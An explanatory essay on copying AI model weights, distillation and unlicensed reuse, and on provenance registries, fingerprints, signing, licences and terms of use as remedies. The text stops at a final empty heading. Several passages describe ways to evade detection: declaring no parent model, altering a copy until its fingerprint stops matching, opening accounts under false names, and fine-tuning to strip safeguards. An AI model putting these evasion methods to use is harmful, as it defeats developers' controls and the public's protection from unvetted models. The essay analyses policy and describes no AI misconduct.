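# Registries of Model Origin, Licences for AI Model Weights, and Legal Remedies Against Unauthorised Extraction

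## What can be taken from an AI model, and how

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a short program that does arithmetic on them. In a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the program turns a passage of text into a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training starts with random weights. A computer compares the model's predictions with real text, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody chooses the final values by hand, and nobody can tell what the model can do by looking at them, but anyone with a copy of the model and enough hardware can run it.

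AI developers complain of three practices: copying a model's weight file without permission, training a rival on the model's answers, and using published weights in breach of their licence. People often call all three "model theft", but they differ a good deal in what the taker gets, and most of the legal and technical disputes depend on those differences.

### Weights are costly to make and cheap to copy

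The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final runs that produced its released models. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. Someone who copies the finished file benefits from all those experiments, including the failed ones, without paying for them.

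Copying a large model's weights can take only a few hours. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). That would fit on one ordinary hard drive and take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. When Willison wrote, seven providers were already selling access to K3, most of them at Moonshot's own price. They had to pay for powerful servers to run the model, but they did not have to train it.

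Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download it and run it on their own machines, whereas customers can reach a closed model only through a paid programming interface or an app (Leung, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*). The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, sees every request, and can cut a customer off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control permanently. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models, points out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can get around its built-in safeguards by training it further. The developer can still use a licence to set conditions on what people may do with the weights.

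### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which credits Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean worked at Google and wanted to move what a large model had learned into a small one, because the most accurate models were too big and slow to serve to large numbers of users.

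Their method relies on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to wrong answers. For a picture of a BMW, a teacher that labels photographs gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The ordinary training label for that picture is just "BMW". A student model that trains on the teacher's full list of probabilities also learns that a BMW is much more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, and it gets similar information from every picture.

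Hinton and colleagues describe an image of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher model gives a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For a differently drawn 2, these probabilities might be reversed. Both images have the same ordinary label, so only the teacher's probabilities show that one looks a little like a 3 and the other a little like a 7.

Numbers that small have almost no effect on training, so the method first evens them out. A network computes a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities by the formula q_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T). T is the "temperature", normally 1, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. Here is the first image at the normal setting and at T = 20, which the paper used for digits (the arithmetic leaves the seven other digits aside):

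| Possible answer | Ordinary label | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.999999 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.27 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.000000001 | 0.19 |

The student trains at the same high temperature until its probabilities are close to those in the last column, then runs at T = 1 in use. On a standard test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when it trained on the ordinary labels alone, and 74 when it also had to match the teacher. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network that trained on labels alone used none of the usual techniques against overfitting. Another experiment gives stronger evidence. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number, the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6%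 of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the teacher's probabilities for images of the other nine digits.

This original form requires the teacher's probabilities. Anyone can get them from an open-weight teacher by running it, but providers of closed models generally return text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore separates "white-box" distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities or internal states, from "black-box" distillation, which uses only its written answers. The standard black-box method is to collect prompts, record the teacher's answers, and train the student to give the same answers to those prompts.

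The term "distillation" has broadened. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) includes more than collecting pairs of prompts and answers. A distiller may also collect reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes out before its final answer, where the provider shows them. A teacher can also act as a judge, grading answers that the student writes, and further training then pushes the student towards whatever scored well. In that case the student may never train on a sentence that the teacher wrote as an answer, which matters for any legal claim based on copying.

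Text carries less information than probabilities, and a better teacher does not always produce a better student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites findings that small models can struggle to learn from the traces of much stronger ones, even when every step is correct. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) tries to reduce a related mismatch by having the teacher rewrite responses in a style close to the student's own. Black-box distillation can therefore fail, and it requires a good deal of engineering and a student that already has some ability.

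All of this is ordinary practice when done with permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) condemns unauthorised distillation but describes the technique as "widely used and legitimate", and says that leading developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers. Some distillation also takes place between rivals. Sokhansanj recounts Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The technique is the same whether or not it is authorised. According to Lee's *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, the legal stakes depend on how the distiller got access to the teacher model and on which contracts or statutes limit that access.

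### Three kinds of taking

Stealing a closed model's weight file and mass querying the model are both unauthorised extraction, because they take something the developer did not agree to give. Unlicensed reuse involves weights that the developer has already published.

**Theft of the weight file.** A thief must either break into the developer's systems or already work there. The thief then has the whole model, with every ability that customers pay for and possibly some they never see, and can run it without paying for queries, train it further, and remove its safeguards. The developer may not notice the theft because the original file stays in place. Any evidence of the copying is in the developer's own access and network records. If the thief offers the model to the public, investigators can look for a fingerprint, a measurable trait of a model's weights or behaviour that points to its origin.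 If the thief runs the model in private, they have nothing to examine. The developer bears the commercial loss, but the public is also at risk, since a stolen model is as hard to recall as a published one and its developer never judged it fit for publication.

**Extraction by mass querying.** Here the weights never leave the developer's servers. Sokhansanj makes this the main reason against speaking of theft: the distiller does not break in to download anything, and the model remains a black box. The distiller ends up with a large collection of text and, after training, a student with weights of its own. The student may come close to the teacher in the areas that the queries covered and fall well short elsewhere. (Researchers have also recovered small parts of closed models' weights through queries, though no published result comes near a working copy.)

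The clearest trace of mass querying is in the provider's logs, which record what each account sent, when and in what volume. Anthropic used such records to attribute the campaigns it reported in February 2026 to three Chinese companies. Outsiders can't see those logs. They can see only the student model, which need not share any weights with the teacher model whose text it was trained on.

The harm is also harder to measure than with a stolen file. Anthropic complains that a competitor can use distillation to gain abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. That is plausible, because leading developers spend so much of their budgets finding out what works. If followers skip that stage, final training runs should take up a larger share of their spending. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in two of the Chinese companies that US agencies accuse of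 mass distillation. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure fits the pattern but the Z.ai figure hardly does, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Distillation is also only one of the ways they list for a follower to catch up, along with published research, rumour and the knowledge that something is possible.

Anthropic also alleges that student models built this way harm the public because they are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Sokhansanj replies that nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities, or whether it preserves or removes safeguards. Sokhansanj wants both questions studied further, perhaps by a government institute, before policymakers go beyond lighter steps such as helping developers share information about fraudulent accounts.

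**Unlicensed reuse of published weights.** Anyone may download published weights, so the wrong lies entirely in using them in breach of their licence. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, for example, lets anyone copy, modify and sell the model free of charge, but sets conditions aimed at large businesses. A company that sells access to language models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions.

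Since the reuser starts from the parent's weights, the derivative may keep measurable similarities to its parent even after much further training, but someone has to look for them. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched a model without disclosing that it had built it on Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), this came out only after Moonshot's staff examined the model. Cursor had a commercial licence through a partner, and Moonshot called the arrangement an "authorized commercial partnership" in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. The reuse was therefore licensed but undisclosed, and a company without a licence could have kept quiet in the same way.

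A developer that released its weights publicly loses a fee or public credit when users don't meet its terms, but it doesn't lose a secret. Customers of the derivative model can also be harmed, because they may not know whose model they are relying on or what conditions come with it.

### Four views on what to do

One proposal is to create provenance registries, shared records in which developers declare which earlier models they built on and under what terms. Supporters expect open records to make false claims about a model's origin easier to expose, and so to discourage extraction and unlicensed reuse.

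Others would rely on contracts, meaning licences for open weights and terms of use for closed models. Developers can already use these to charge large users, require credit or forbid customers to train rival models. On this view, the task is to draft the terms well and enforce them.

A third group regards mass extraction as theft by foreign competitors and wants governments to punish it through measures such as sanctions and prosecutions. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026) supports the group's factual case. The three US agencies accept distillation as "legitimate and useful" in research but condemn its use at industrial scale to extract restricted capabilities.

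Opponents of new rights, including Sokhansanj, would use largely existing laws against fraudulent accounts and the evasion of access controls. They fear that property rights in a model's outputs would let a few leading companies stop others from learning from their work, even though these companies learned from everyone else's.

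## The view that registries of model origin would deter extraction

Cursor didn't tell customers at launch that it had built its coding model on Kimi K2.5. If it had declared this in a provenance registry, customers could have looked it up.

The case for a registry rests on how hard it is to check a model's origin today. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, hosts more than 2 million of them. Researchers at the networking company Cisco publish tools for tracing a model's origin, and the company warns that uploaders can fake the documentation on Hugging Face and that often nobody verifies a claim to have trained a model from scratch. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, also sees no way to trace a model on such a site back to its creator. Because nobody asks where weights came from, a company that copies and renames a rival's published weights may not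 have to lie about their origin.

A registry would leave a company that has copied another's model with three options. It can name the parent model, which invites a demand for a licence fee or public credit. It can leave the parent out, but then it has signed and dated a false statement, which is easier to punish than silence and casts doubt on everything else it signs. Or it can stay off the registry, which works only as long as hosting sites and customers don't insist on an entry. If every option has a drawback, fewer companies should copy in the first place. Honest developers also benefit, since they can answer some false accusations by pointing to an earlier entry of their own.

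The main weakness of this view is that a registry relies on what companies declare, and the companies it should deter have the most reason to declare nothing. If a company copied weights, an investigator who obtains the weights file may still recognise the original model. But if a company trained its own weights on the outputs of a rival's closed model, it can declare "no parent", and an investigator will find far less in the file to contradict it.

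### One entry, from deposit to dispute

Suppose Alder, an invented company, deposits an open-weight model on 1 March. In September it accuses a rival, Birch, of selling a derivative under another name.

Alder's entry begins with a hash of the weight file. Anyone who has a weight file can compute its hash, and a match with the entry shows that the file is identical to Alder's. But if Birch changes a single weight in its copy, the hash will be completely different, and nobody can tell from the two hashes that the files are related.

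Hashes fail to link even many honest copies to the original model. People who run models on their own computers mostly use quantized versions, in which someone, often a third party, has rounded the weights to save space. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face. Two contained no weight file, and an outsider could not exactly recreate the published file in any of the other 198 from the information on record. The original weights and other inputs were available for 148 of the 198, but no publisher had recorded the software build that did the rounding, which affects the result. In a trial on four repositories, however, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on ordinary PC processors after supplying two technical settings that the publishers had left out. A registry could therefore link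 many quantized copies to their original models if publishers recorded much more about how they made them.

Next, Alder signs the hash with a private cryptographic key, and others check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone holding Alder's key vouched for this exact file. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a certain hash, that someone made it by a certain process from certain inputs, and that it has some other property, such as a test score. Each claim holds only "as attested by identity A". Readers decide whether to trust A, and can withdraw that trust if a claim proves false.

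The Coalition for Secure AI also presents signing as protection for intellectual property, because if a producer signs all its models, nobody else can pass off a model as that producer's. But Birch wants to sell Alder's work as its own. It can sign the copied file with its own key, and its signature will be as valid as Alder's.

Alder then declares its model's parents and how it used them, or declares that there are none. This proves only what Alder said, but it commits Alder to one account, which an opponent can later compare with training records or the testimony of former staff. The licence field also proves only what Alder said. It shows which terms Alder offered on 1 March, so Alder can't quietly tighten them and apply the new version to earlier users, but it doesn't show that a court would enforce them.

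Alder also deposits a fingerprint. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint can survive further training, though how reliably is disputed. Cisco has published fingerprints for about 150 base models together with its free Model Provenance Kit, which can compare an unknown model against the whole set. Alder could plant a watermark in the weights before release as well, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that making watermarks resist later changes to the model is an open problem. If Alder's fingerprint is published, Birch can test its copy against it and keep altering the copy until the two no longer match.

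Finally, an independent service stamps the entry with the date. The stamp shows that the file existed by 1 March, but not that Alder made it. If Birch had stolen the weights in February and deposited them at once, Birch would have the earlier entry, so developers have a reason to deposit early. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as soon as training ends, since an insider could tamper with a model between training and publication.

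When Alder files its challenge in September, the hashes differ, both signatures are valid, Alder has the earlier date, and the fingerprints match closely. This evidence justifies an inquiry but doesn't settle the case, because two models can also match if both descend from a third. Whoever decides the dispute will want to see Birch's training logs and intermediate versions of its model, and the registry needs a rule for what happens if Birch refuses.

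Now suppose Alder's model was closed and Birch trained its own weights on millions of the model's answers. Alder's hash, signature and weight fingerprint all concern a file that Birch never had. The only useful parts of the record are the date and Birch's declaration, if it made one.

### Existing designs

Most of the systems that developers, researchers and governments have designed serve other purposes, and each supplies only part of such an entry.

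*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a register of the most capable models for safety oversight. Before deploying a model, developers would report its size, the computing power and data used to train it, its test results and its security measures. The recommended fields include the origin of the training data but not the parent model. The threshold for registration would be above the models of 2024, and developers could keep details up to date for only the most capable models in a family. This design suits a government watching for new dangers, but a small student model or a lightly retrained copy might never reach the threshold, and most of each entry would be confidential.

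The state filings that McKernon and colleagues found in 2024 recorded even less about what a model was derived from. China required providers of algorithms that generate content or can sway public opinion to file their name, field of application and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. The EU's register of high-risk systems mainly listed contacts. A 2023 US executive order came closer by requiring some developers of very large models to report who owned the weights and how they protected them, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

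*Is Your AI Truly Yours?* (Sai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents IBIS, a prototype that does record descent. It uses a blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can alter, to link registries of datasets, licences and models. Each retrained model's entry names its source model, so its owner can trace it back through every ancestor to the datasets and licences behind them. Both parties must sign a licence, which makes it better evidence than a one-sided declaration. A model's entry, however, needs only its owner's signature, and only the owner can read it, a restriction Sai and colleagues chose to protect commercial secrets. An honest company can use IBIS to prove that it had permission, but a developer who suspects copying can't search it for descendants of its own model.

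Signing is the most widely adopted element. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has since March 2025 signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, using OpenSSF's format. Fewer people use the signatures, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing them on download is still a manual job.

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, would extend signing to a whole chain of records. A developer would sign a record of its training data, then one for the weights that refers back to the data, and so on through quantized copies and deployment to each answer the model gives. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. Sharif intends it to become a standard, but it isn't one. Such drafts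 lapse after six months unless renewed, and the IETF says to cite them only as "work in progress". The first version dates from March 2026, and Liu and Tsai cite a second from August.

Sharif names mass distillation as one of the threats that motivate the scheme, but its chain of signatures offers limited protection. The chain can expose a seller who passes off a distilled copy as the original, because that seller can't produce the original's signatures. But a distiller who markets the copy as a new model can sign a new chain for it. Sharif's draft does not cover fingerprints and watermarks, which might contradict that chain.

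In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for an AI "bill of materials", an ingredient list that accompanies a piece of software. These guidelines contain the most direct request for disclosure of a distillation teacher. The list should include each model's hash, licence, date and producer, and a description of its lineage that covers earlier models used for fine-tuning or distillation. CycloneDX, a standard format for such lists, already has a "pedigree" field for a model's ancestors. The G7 guidelines are voluntary, and each list covers one system, so someone would still have to collect the lists before a developer could search them for its own models.

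Uploaders to Hugging Face can name the model they started from, but they do not have to prove it. Hosting sites are still the closest thing to a working public registry of parent models. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* notes that open-weight libraries often lack robust ways to verify lineage, and lists unauthorised redistribution and false claims of origin among the resulting problems.

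### What counts as a parent

A form that asks for parents also needs a definition. Cisco complains that one reviewer can call two models related and another can call them independent, both with defensible reasons. In April 2026 it published the Model Provenance Constitution to settle such cases. Under this standard, two models are linked if at least one of five conditions holds:

- **Direct descent:** training of the later model started from the earlier one's trained weights.
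- **Indirect descent:** the later model was a student and the earlier one its teacher.
- **Mechanical transformation:** someone quantized, pruned, merged or reformatted the earlier model.
- **Identity:** the files are the same, byte for byte.
- **Transitivity:** any chain of these links connects the two.

Because of the last condition, a model four steps removed from Kimi K2.5 still counts as its descendant.

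The Constitution also lists eight kinds of similarity that don't count as descent. A team may rebuild a published design from scratch, as OpenLLaMA's developers did with Meta's Llama. Models in one family may differ in size, or come from separate training runs on different data. Two runs may start from the same random seed. Separate teams may arrive at similar designs, or at models that happen to have the same dimensions. Models may also share a vocabulary or a training objective. Cisco excluded these deliberately because, if a common design were enough, a licence on one model might apply to every model built in the same style.

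Cisco accepts any of three kinds of evidence for a link between models: official documentation from the releasing organisation that names the parent and the method; a check of the files by hash, layer-by-layer comparison or a repeatable derivation; or an authoritative outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited. When the evidence is doubtful, Cisco treats the models as independent, reasoning that a wrong accusation does immediate harm, whereas a missed link can still be found in later audits.

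That rule is fair to the accused, but it makes a registry a weaker deterrent. A company that hides a parent model won't document it, and if the company keeps its own model closed, outsiders can't compare the files. Cisco's own fingerprints don't solve this problem. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a report by Cisco and the model-testing company VAIL, treats a fingerprint as a "detection signal" that can support a finding of descent but can't establish one alone.

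The same report counts "formal" distillation as provenance, but training on synthetic data (text that another model wrote) "currently is not" enough by itself. Training a student model to match its teacher's probabilities is clearly formal distillation. The standard method of black-box distillation, which Anthropic complained of in February 2026, is to collect millions of answers from a closed model and train on them. A company that does this can say that it merely generated synthetic data. If a registry adopted the report's distinction, many extractors could truthfully leave the parent field empty.

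NVIDIA documents that some of its Nemotron models started from the weights of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, while others started from Llama or from NVIDIA's own weights. It also documents using Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues point out that a Nemotron model with no Qwen weights may still have learned from text that Qwen generated. A registry that followed the Constitution would record no link to Qwen in that case.

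One reason to define descent narrowly is that the web now contains a great deal of AI-written text. If training on any of it made a model a descendant, the parent field would soon be meaningless. Chang and colleagues avoid this by putting models that supplied data, labels or grades in a separate category, "model-mediated training influence". In August 2026 Cisco suggested that bills of materials could list synthetic-data generators, teachers and reward models (which grade a model's answers during training). However it defines descent, a registry could likewise include a separate field for teachers, which extractors would have to lie to leave empty.

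### What an entry could do in court

Under US law, an entry in a private model registry is only evidence. Members could agree by contract to give entries more weight, for example by accepting an arbitrator's decision on a challenge, but that wouldn't bind companies that never joined. Congress would have to pass a statute to do that.

Such a statute might borrow from copyright law. The US Copyright Office registers claims to works and records related documents, such as transfers and licences. Registration is optional, but Sai and colleagues explain that it provides authoritative evidence of ownership and makes the owner eligible for statutory damages, which don't require proof of loss.

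One way a registry could deter extraction is by giving notice of a model's licence. Under section 205 of the Copyright Act, a properly recorded document about a registered work puts everyone on notice of its contents, whether or not they have read it. A similar rule for models would stop Birch, and anyone who hosts or buys Birch's model, from claiming not to know about Alder's licence. This would help most with open weights, which can pass through many hands, since direct customers of a closed model have already accepted its terms of use.

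Section 205 also decides which buyer wins if an owner sells the same copyright twice. The first buyer wins by recording the sale within a month of signing (two months if it was signed abroad), or at any time before the second buyer records. Otherwise the second buyer can win by recording first, provided they paid and acted in good faith without notice of the earlier sale. A date can decide between the buyers because they claim the same right from the same seller. But a dispute over a model's origin is usually about whether one file came from another. Alder can use its early date to help answer a charge of copying Birch, but not to show that Birch copied Alder.

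The strongest effect of registration is a presumption that the facts on the certificate are true. A US court applies it until the other side produces evidence against those facts, if the author registered the work before publication or within five years after it. For a model, a presumption about the date, the hash and the licence terms would do little harm, because an independent service can confirm all three, but a presumption about who made the model would be dangerous. A thief who deposited first would start the case with an advantage, and a careless or dishonest developer could use an entry to support a false claim. Congress could limit this risk by requiring the accused to produce training records only after the accuser had shown a close match and a plausible opportunity to copy.

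None of this creates a right to enforce, and it is doubtful whether copyright covers weights at all.

### How large the penalty would have to be

A simple calculation shows how much a registry could contribute to deterrence. Suppose that extraction saves a company an amount S. The company pays a penalty F only if someone detects the extraction, then proves it, and then enforces the result. Call the probabilities of these steps d, p and e, each on the assumption that the step before it succeeded. If the company keeps the saving either way and cares only about its average gain, extraction stops paying once

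F > S / (d × p × e).

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities. The saving is $50 million throughout.

| Situation | Detection | Proof | Enforcement | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights, no registry | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | $500 million |
| Copied weights, with a registry | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | $139 million |
| The same, with a copier largely out of the courts' reach | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | $1.4 billion |
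| The same copier, with perfect detection and proof | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | $1 billion |
| Training on a rival's answers, with a registry | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | $1.1 billion |

On these numbers, a registry cuts the necessary penalty for a copier within reach of the courts from $500 million to $139 million, because it makes detection and proof more likely. It has no direct effect on enforcement, so if the copier is in a country where the owner can rarely collect, even a perfect registry leaves the necessary penalty at $1 billion. The figure is similar for distillation, but there the reason is that the registry adds so little proof.

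Penalties of that size may be impossible to impose. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers who fail to register be fined a percentage of their annual turnover, and cite the EU's data protection law, which allows up to 4%. At that rate, a company would need a turnover of about $3.5 billion to be fined $139 million, and about $35 billion to be fined $1.4 billion. Many companies that might extract a model are far smaller. Courts can award damages on top of a fine, but the company's assets limit how much it can pay in total.

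The calculation also leaves out differences between companies. A company that fears for its reputation may give up extraction at a much lower penalty, while one that expects to be bought or go bankrupt before any judgment may ignore a higher one. The necessary penalty also rises in proportion to the saving, which might be far more than $50 million.

### Duties on hosts, clouds and buyers

The obvious objection is that honest developers would declare their teacher models, while the companies that caused the problem would leave the forms blank or lie. McKernon and colleagues expect a similar problem with their safety registry. They accept that developers have reasons to avoid reporting, and that a registry may be neither accurate nor useful unless non-compliance has consequences.

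McKernon and colleagues would put the main duty on businesses that use a model covered by the register. These businesses would have to check that the model is registered, and would face fines if they didn't. Similar duties already exist: banks have to verify who their customers are, and US pharmacies have to check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug. To make the check easy, the registry would publish a searchable list with a unique identifier for each model and issue certificates to registered developers. McKernon and colleagues think this would work best between businesses, and see little point in prosecuting individual users.

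A provenance registry could place a similar duty on hosting sites, cloud companies that rent out computers to run models, and large buyers. This changes the deterrence calculation because an extractor abroad may ignore a foreign judgment but still need foreign customers. If hosts and buyers refused the model in 80% of proven cases, the probability of enforcement would rise to 0.8, and losing sales worth about $87 million in profit would be enough to cancel out the $50 million saving.

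Checking that a registry entry exists doesn't show that it is true. A distiller can register its model, write "no parent" and receive a certificate. Hosts would therefore have to check the entry's accuracy too. To detect copied weights, they could compare each upload with the deposited fingerprints and ask for an explanation of any close match. The Coalition for Secure AI already wants model hubs to check signatures on upload and reject suspicious models.

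For distillation, buyers may have more leverage than hosts. Cisco advises organisations to ask vendors for evidence of base models, distillation teachers and licences before they deploy a model. A buyer could write the vendor's answers into the contract as a warranty. If the vendor lied, the buyer would have its own claim, and no court would need to decide who owns a model's outputs. Someone would still have to prove the lie, but the teacher's query logs may provide part of the evidence by showing that accounts linked to the vendor sent millions of requests. The logs can't show what the vendor did with the teacher's responses, but a vendor that had signed a statement that it used no teacher would need to explain those requests.

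These duties apply only in the countries that impose them, so they don't affect an extractor elsewhere that sells only at home or uses the model only inside its own business. McKernon and colleagues want to keep thousands of low-risk models out of the registry. But a registry meant to catch derivatives has to cover small models too, and Hugging Face alone would supply millions of entries, most of them from people who have extracted nothing. If a site faced a fine for hosting a copy but no penalty for rejecting a legitimate model, it would have good reason to remove anything with a suspicious match, and small developers would have the most trouble proving that they had done their own work.

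## The view that licences and terms of use should do the work

A registry can show which terms Alder offered on 1 March, but those terms help Alder only if they bind Birch. Some developers and officials expect such terms to be binding. Contracts need no new statute, and each developer can write its own. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to the use policy for its Llama models. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain terms to accompany models. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, cite both as examples of what they think is misplaced confidence in such terms.

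### What a licence can do

A licence is permission to do something that the law would otherwise forbid. Copyright normally lets the author of a program stop others from copying it. If the author permits copying on condition that every copy carries the author's name, anyone who removes the name has no permission and infringes the copyright.

The leading US case is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen published free software for controlling model trains. Its licence let anyone copy and change the files if they kept the authors' names and copyright notices and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files into a commercial product without meeting these requirements. The trial court treated the requirements as promises, which would have left Jacobsen with only a claim for breach of contract. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, ruled that they were conditions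 of the permission, so a user who ignored them could be liable for copyright infringement. The difference matters because someone who gives software away has few lost sales to claim under a contract, whereas a copyright owner can ask a court to stop the copying, even by people who never saw the licence.

That remedy depends on an underlying right. It is doubtful that copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, nobody needs permission to copy them, and a user who breaks a licence condition loses nothing. The developer still has a contract, but under the rule of privity a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Alder can sue Birch for breach of contract if Birch clicked "I agree" on Alder's own download page, but not if Birch got the same file from a stranger who had reposted it without the terms.

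Some of the people who write open licences share the doubt about copyright. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that Mike Dolan of the Linux Foundation considers weights to be data, not copyrightable works. The foundation's own model licence, OpenMDW, is permissive. If no right exists in the weights, that matters little for a permissive licence, whose main purpose is to reassure users that they may use the model, but much more for a licence that charges or restricts them.

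### What the main open-weight licences require

Open-weight licences differ most in how they treat distillation. The table compares six families, with Gemma split in two because Google changed its licence.

| Model and licence | May outputs train other models? | Does a distilled model count as a derivative? | Must users name the parent? | What large commercial users owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta's own) | Yes, with a naming rule | No express definition, but the naming rule covers it | Yes, at the start of the new model's name | A separate licence above 700 million monthly users |
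| Gemma 1 to 3 (Google's own) | Yes, within Google's use restrictions | Yes, expressly | In a notice file with each copy | Nothing extra |
| Gemma 4 and most Qwen models (Apache 2.0) | Yes | Not addressed | Only by keeping existing notices | Nothing extra |
| DeepSeek R1 (MIT) | Yes, by DeepSeek's express statement | DeepSeek lists distillation among permitted derivative works | Only by keeping the existing notice | Nothing extra |
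| Kimi K2.5 (modified MIT) | Yes | Not addressed | Only large users, beyond keeping the notice | Display of "Kimi K2.5" in the product |
| Stable Diffusion (CreativeML OpenRAIL-M) | Yes, within the use restrictions | Yes, expressly | By keeping existing notices | Nothing extra |

Meta has relaxed its restrictions on the use of Llama's outputs. The Llama 3 licence forbade using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", wording that *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire* (Duan, Du and colleagues, 2025) quotes as an example of legal risk. Meta has allowed this use since Llama 3.1, but anyone who releases a model trained on Llama's outputs must give it a name beginning with "Llama".

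Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has a threshold of 700 million users, measured in the month before the model's release. The threshold therefore applies to companies that were already that large, but not to a start-up that reaches 700 million users later. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* has the same threshold.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* made the broadest claim. They defined "Model Derivatives" to include any model made to perform similarly to Gemma by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or output, and they expressly mentioned training on synthetic data. The definition closely follows the OpenRAIL licences, which combine free use with a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who distributed a derivative had to include Google's use restrictions in their agreement with the next user. On paper, the terms could therefore pass from Gemma to a model trained on its output, and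 then to models trained on that model's output.

BigCode, a research project that built open models for writing code, used a similar chain. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) explains that anyone who shares BigCode's model, or a modified version, must pass on the same or similar restrictions and provide documentation at least as good as the original.

Google has given up this claim for its newest open models. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google announced a move to the standard Apache 2.0 licence so that developers could build without having "to navigate prescriptive terms of service". Alibaba's Qwen models mostly use Apache too, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Developers who publish weights usually want as many people as possible to build on them, and every restriction gives a business's lawyers a reason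 to choose another model.

### Terms that forbid building a rival

Closed models come with stricter contracts. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms barred customers from using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI. Its business terms had the same ban, with exceptions such as in-house classifiers and fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service. Anthropic's commercial terms barred customers from using its service to build a competing product, including by training competing models, unless Anthropic approved. Google's terms for the Gemini API barred the development of competing models and attempts to extract or replicate the underlying models, including their weights.

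OpenAI's ban covered what customers did with the output, while Anthropic's and Google's mainly covered how customers used the service. In either case, a company that gets a collection of answers from someone else has not agreed to the terms. It is also unclear what counts as "competing". A bank that trains a small support chatbot on Claude's answers no longer needs to buy that service from Anthropic, but few people would call the bank a competitor.

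One practical advantage of these terms is that a provider can close a customer's account without going to court. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no enforcement other than some account suspensions. No model developer had sued over such terms for money or an injunction. Closing accounts slows a distiller down, but it doesn't undo training already done, and a determined distiller can open new accounts under false names.

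### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

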